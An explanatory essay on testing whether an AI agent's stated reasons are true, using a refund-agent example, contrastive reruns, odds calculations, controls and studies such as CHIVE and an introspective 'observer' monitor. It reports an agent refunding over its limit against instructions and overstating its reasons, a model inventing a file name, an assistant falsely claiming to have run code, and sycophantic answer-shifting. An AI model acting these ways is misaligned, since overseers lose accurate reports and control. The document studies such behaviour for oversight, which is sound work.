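Suppose a model predicts people's choices between gambles, and its explanation is that people dislike losses more than they like equal gains. Good predictions don't establish this, because a general dislike of risk could produce many of the same choices. A convincing explanation doesn't establish it either, because a model with prior access to the choices could apply the familiar vocabulary of loss aversion to them afterwards. Wang suggests tests such as changing the point from which people count gains and losses, or using pairs of gambles on which loss aversion and risk aversion lead to different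 choices. If the explanation passes these tests, researchers can say that sensitivity to losses explains choices in that setting, but not that the model explains human decisions in general.

The standard also works well for agents. The supervisor's target is the effect of the refund limit on whether the agent refunds rather than escalates. Wang doesn't ask researchers to name a foil, so the supervisor has to add the foil herself.

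### Rerunning the agent from the same point

The supervisor should use simulated tools for the reruns so that the agent doesn't issue hundreds of real refunds. If the agent reasoned before acting, the rerun has to start before that reasoning, which may include the claim that $40 is under the limit and so contradict an edited price of $60. The new price also has to replace the old one everywhere, including in the order record.

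CHIVE offers a precedent for testing an agent that takes many steps. One of its two sources of prompts is PETRI, a tool in which one model leads another through a long simulated scenario, playing the user and inventing the results of tool calls. CHIVE cut each transcript at every turn where the tested model had to respond, and used the text before each cut as a separate prompt. For Qwen3-8B, running 173 scenarios twice each produced 2,061 prompts. The supervisor could similarly cut her agent's transcript just before the refund and edit what came earlier.

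Rerunning only the last step measures a factor's effect on that step with the earlier steps held fixed, so it can miss a factor that worked through those earlier steps. Suppose the mention of a journalist brother led the agent to look up the shop's press policy, where it found an instruction to escalate. If the supervisor deletes the mention but leaves the policy in the transcript, the agent will probably still escalate, and the mention will seem not to have mattered. If she deletes the mention and reruns the whole episode, the agent may never look up the policy. She would usually want to rerun the whole episode to answer "Why did you escalate rather than refund?" Rerunning only the last step as well would then show how much of the mention's effect depended on the lookup.

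Some of CHIVE's investigations concern agents' actions. In one, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel. Gemma 3 27B called a tool to fetch the goals of a channel named "xqc". That name appeared only once in the prompt, as the default setting of a different tool. When the investigator changed the default to a made-up name, the model stopped asking for "xqc". In another case, a model invented a file name for a tool call. Its instructions included the rule "NO other text", and without that rule it pointed out that the file was missing. This second case has a clear foil, because the rule explains why the model invented a file name rather than reporting the missing file.

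### Comparing the odds

Suppose the supervisor runs the original complaint 200 times, then 200 more times with a $60 kettle. All the counts in this example are invented.

| | Refund | Escalate | Ask for a receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 kettle | 120 | 60 | 20 |
| $60 kettle | 60 | 100 | 40 |

The odds of refunding rather than escalating fall from 2 to 0.6, so the contrastive effect of the amount, the change in log odds, is:

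ln(120/60) − ln(60/100) ≈ 1.20

To see how much of this could be chance, she needs the standard error, which depends on the four counts:

standard error = √(1/120 + 1/60 + 1/60 + 1/100) ≈ 0.227

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 0.76 to 1.65. Being under the limit therefore multiplied the odds of refunding rather than escalating by between 2.1 and 5.2, which makes the amount a discriminating reason.

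The agent's claim that it would have escalated was still too strong, because at $60 it escalated in only half the runs. It also violated its instructions by refunding 60 customers whose claims were over its limit. The supervisor may care more about that than about the explanation.

The width of the interval depends on the number of runs, and halving it takes four times as many. CHIVE measures each rate from 30 responses. With 30 runs of each version in the same proportions, the interval would extend from about 0.05 to 2.35, which barely excludes zero. If the agent never takes one of the actions, a common way to keep the log odds defined is to add a half to every count.

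CHIVE can use just 30 responses because it keeps only clear cases. It counts a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed the rate by at most 15, and drops the cases in between. The $60 kettle reduced refunds from 60% to 30%, a 30-point change, so CHIVE would have dropped that case. Many of the reasons that affect an agent's choices may have effects in this middle range.

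### Edits that change several things at once

The $60 kettle is over the limit, but it is also more expensive than the $40 kettle. An agent that ignored the limit and grew more cautious as the price rose might produce the same counts. To separate these effects, the supervisor can raise the price without crossing the limit, then lower the limit in the agent's instructions without changing the price.

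| | Refund | Escalate | Ask | Effect on refunding rather than escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 kettle, $50 limit | 120 | 60 | 20 | (original) |
| $60 kettle, $50 limit | 60 | 100 | 40 | 1.20 (0.76 to 1.65) |
| $48 kettle, $50 limit | 116 | 62 | 22 | 0.07 (−0.37 to 0.50) |
| $40 kettle, $30 limit | 64 | 98 | 38 | 1.12 (0.68 to 1.56) |

The price had little effect below the refund limit, and lowering the limit had nearly the same effect as raising the price above it. These results fit the answer "the amount was under my refund limit" much better than "the amount was small".

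Changing only one factor is hard in long transcripts. CHIVE's investigators sometimes changed several factors in one edit, and edits to transcripts of more than 1,000 tokens sometimes altered other things by accident. The pipeline therefore has another model, which doesn't see the results, compare the original and edited transcripts and describe what changed. This check flagged about 10% of the edits for changing more than one factor. An agent also redoes each edit from its description, and about 10% of the claims failed to reproduce. The supervisor can copy both checks by asking a colleague who hasn't seen the counts to list the differences between the two complaints, and another to write a second version of the edit from a one-line description. If the two versions of the edit have very different effects, the wording may be responsible rather than the factor.

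### Other foils and joint removal

Every run records which action the agent took, so the supervisor can test another foil without more runs. The amount's effect on the choice of refunding rather than asking for a receipt is ln(120/20) − ln(60/40), or about 1.39, with an interval from 0.77 to 2.01, so the amount helps to explain that choice too. Its effect on the choice of escalating rather than asking for a receipt is 0.18, with an interval from −0.44 to 0.81. The amount therefore affects whether the agent refunds, but has no clear effect on which of the other two actions it takes.

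One CHIVE investigation shows why it matters to count how often a model picks each alternative. Qwen3-8B had to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 runs, and its reasoning included the claim that the show had been a big hit. When the investigator moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 runs, although the show was just as famous. List position is therefore a discriminating reason that the model did not mention. Fame may still have contributed, and testing that would mean putting an obscure show first. The investigation recorded only whether the model picked *Phineas and Ferb*, so we can't tell from it why the model chose that show rather than any particular alternative.

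Additional reasons take more work to test than additional foils, because the supervisor has to remove the reasons both separately and together. In the earlier case of the $400 coffee machine, the supervisor could find the two reasons for escalating only by removing both at once.

The opposite pattern also occurs. CHIVE found that Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code defining a function, randomNum, with two inputs named "max" and "min". The code multiplies a random fraction by the first input, rounds it down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma described the output as ranging only up to "max". These were the error rates after the investigator renamed the inputs:

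| Names of the inputs | Error rate | Effect of the renaming on log odds |
|---|---|---|
| max, min | 87% | (original) |
| a, min | 17% | 3.5 |
| max, offset | 7% | 4.5 |
| a, b | 3% | 5.2 |

An explanation that cited only the name "max" or only the name "min" would pass a removal test. But neither name causes many errors without the other, so either explanation would be incomplete, as the effects in the last column show. If the two names worked independently, changing both would have an effect of about 8.0, the sum of the separate effects. The actual effect is much smaller because changing one name already prevents most of the errors. For the coffee machine, the joint effect was far larger than the sum because each reason was a backup for the other. The supervisor can use this comparison as a rough guide, though Gemma's effects are imprecise with 30 responses per version.

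### Controls

An irrelevant edit shows how much the odds move when nothing important has changed. The supervisor could change the kettle's colour, but it's better to change something that could easily have mattered. In the investigation of Gemma's error, the function came from a script for animating rain, and the surrounding code might have confused the model. When the investigator deleted that code, the error rate hardly changed, going from 87% to 93%. Some choices are unstable under any edit. CHIVE's developers found that small changes to a prompt could change the name of a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna for no apparent reason. If the agent's odds shift as much with the kettle's colour as with its price, the supervisor shouldn't believe either effect.

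A second control tests whether the agent's answers draw on information that an outsider lacks. The supervisor gives the transcript to another model, asks it the same question about the agent, and tests its answers with the same reruns. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, explanations from other models gave observers most of the benefit of a model's own. If the reruns support the other model's answers as often as the agent's, the agent's answers may still be true, but they are no better than informed guesses. The comparison requires many answers, because a single correct one could come either from information only the agent has or from a good guess based on the transcript.

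The third control swaps the recorded action for one the agent almost never takes, such as closing the complaint without a reply. If the agent defends that action as fluently as it defended the refund, its fluency is not evidence that it is reporting a real reason.

The last control, blind matching, checks whether the stated reasons bear on the choice. Suppose the supervisor collects 20 explanations of refunds and 20 of escalations, all for the same complaint, and deletes any words that name the action. A colleague then sorts them into refunds and escalations. By guessing, the colleague would get about 20 right. If the colleague gets 22 right, most of the reasons probably apply to both actions, like "The customer was upset and needed help." If the colleague gets 36 right, the reasons distinguish the two actions. They could still be false, since an agent can invent a reason that fits only the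 action it took. The supervisor can therefore use blind matching to rule out an explanation, but needs the reruns to confirm one.

When an explanation fails, another model can suggest other reasons for the investigator to test. CHIVE's developers described four unusual behaviours to two Claude models without revealing the causes, which other researchers had found by examining a model's internals. In at least 60% of attempts, the models named the reported cause among their first three guesses. Reading the internals may be of limited help in choosing between the candidates. Three tools that describe a model's internal activity did not improve another model's predictions of which edits would matter. The tools usually detected both the factor and the behaviour, but their descriptions almost never included a causal link between the two.

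### Forcing the foil

Researchers in automated planning answer contrastive questions by making the planner do what the questioner expected. A planner is a program that finds a sequence of actions to reach a goal, usually the most efficient one. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) asked 15 people what they wanted to know about plans in three scenarios. Of their 168 questions, 157 began with "why", and 151 fitted one of seven contrastive types. In the most common type, with 75 questions, people asked why the plan included an action rather than leaving it out. In another 35, they asked why it used one action rather than another.

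One method turns the foil into a constraint, adds it to the planning problem and has the same planner solve the problem again. The user then compares the new plan with the old one and can add further constraints.

In their example, two robots called Tom and Jerry move pallets between six shelves arranged in a ring. Jerry has to carry a pallet from shelf 3 to shelf 6 and goes by way of shelves 4 and 5. A user might ask why Jerry travels from shelf 4 to shelf 5 rather than avoiding that stretch. The planner would then look for a plan without it. Jerry's current route takes 9 units of travel time, and the other way round the ring takes 16. A plan that sent Jerry that way would show the user how much time the original route saves. If the new plan were better, the user would have found a mistake in the original, which can happen because planners don't always find the best plan.

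Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations can't answer questions about the planning process. This matters less for a planner that minimises cost, because a higher cost is a reason for it to reject a plan. But a language model may choose without comparing costs. If the supervisor makes the agent escalate and lets it carry on, she might learn that escalating takes three days longer. That would justify the refund, but it wouldn't show that the agent gave the refund for that reason.

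Forcing the foil is still a useful addition to the reruns, because an explanation can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose the agent says it refunded the money instead of escalating because a refund settled the matter faster. Forcing an escalation tests whether the refund was faster. Rerunning the agent after telling it in its instructions that escalations are handled the same day tests whether speed affected its choice.

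### Training models to explain unexpected behaviour

Training models on the results of experiments like these might make them better at answering such questions. *Would this change your answer?* turned CHIVE's investigations into training data for Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. The models learned to answer "Why did you do that?" with a full report listing the likely causes, the edit that supported each one, and the explanations that experiments had ruled out. This format is good for a supervisor because every cause comes with a test she can run.

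In one hint test, an explanation counted as correct if it credited the hint, such as the user's own opinion, exactly when the hint had changed the answer. Training raised the larger model's accuracy from 59% to 68%, compared with 64% for Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. The smaller model didn't improve. It learned to mention the hint, but not to tell when the hint had made a difference. When it judged who was at fault in a personal dispute, it credited the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where that opinion had mattered and 82% of those where it hadn't.

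Both models did better when they only had to say whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. They roughly matched Opus 4.8 on CHIVE's own claims. But they don't seem to have used any special access to themselves, because Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) builds on the same method and reaches a different conclusion. It gives a model a second role, the observer, which answers questions about what the model does in its usual role as an assistant. The observer shares the assistant's parameters and can draw on its internal computations, but training rewards the observer only for accuracy. The assistant doesn't see the observer's answers, so a supervisor could question the observer midway through a task without affecting what the assistant does next. In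 one example, the assistant falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user asked about it, but the observer reported that the claim was false.

The researchers trained an observer on Qwen3.6-27B and had it judge whether the assistant had misbehaved, for instance by lying or by shifting its answer towards the user's view. Its average AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.776 for asking the assistant directly. Two larger models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647, which the researchers take as evidence that sharing the assistant's parameters helps. That inference seems weak, because a more capable outside model that had no such training and only read the transcripts scored 0.828. The two larger models may have learned the task badly.

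The observer was tested on whether the assistant had behaved in a certain way, not on why it had done one thing rather than another. Some of its training was closer to a contrastive question, because it had to estimate how likely a behaviour would be after an edit. A supervisor could ask such an observer how likely the agent would be to refund, escalate or ask for a receipt if the kettle cost $60. She would get estimates for every foil at once and could check them on a sample of complaints.

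### What the procedure costs

A complete CHIVE investigation, with 10 to 15 experiments of 30 responses each, costs about $1.90 in fees for the investigating model. About half of that pays for the experiments and most of the rest for checking the conclusions. A lighter version costs about $0.90, and a cheaper investigating model can cut the cost by more than 90%. These figures exclude the cost of running the model under investigation, which is likely to be larger for an agent that takes dozens of steps.

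The supervisor's four versions of the kettle complaint took 800 runs. Testing every combination of reasons soon becomes impractical, because two reasons need four versions but five need 32, or 6,400 runs at 200 each. A sensible alternative is to screen the reasons with about 30 runs each, then use 200 new runs to test those that seem to matter, including at least one version with all the suspected reasons removed. She should leave the screening runs out of the final estimate, because chance partly determined which reasons she picked. She should also expect some false alarms, since if she tests 20 reasons that make no difference, about one of the 95% intervals will exclude zero by chance.

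Even so, she can't do this for every refund. She could test a sample of each common type of decision and investigate individual actions only when they did real harm. A result for damaged kettles may not hold for stolen parcels, and a new version of the model or its instructions can change the odds. So, following Wang, she should record the foil, the edit, the controls and the range of complaints alongside any conclusion. For the kettle, the conclusion might be "On complaints about damaged goods under $50, being within the limit makes this version of the agent two to five times as likely to refund, relative to escalating."
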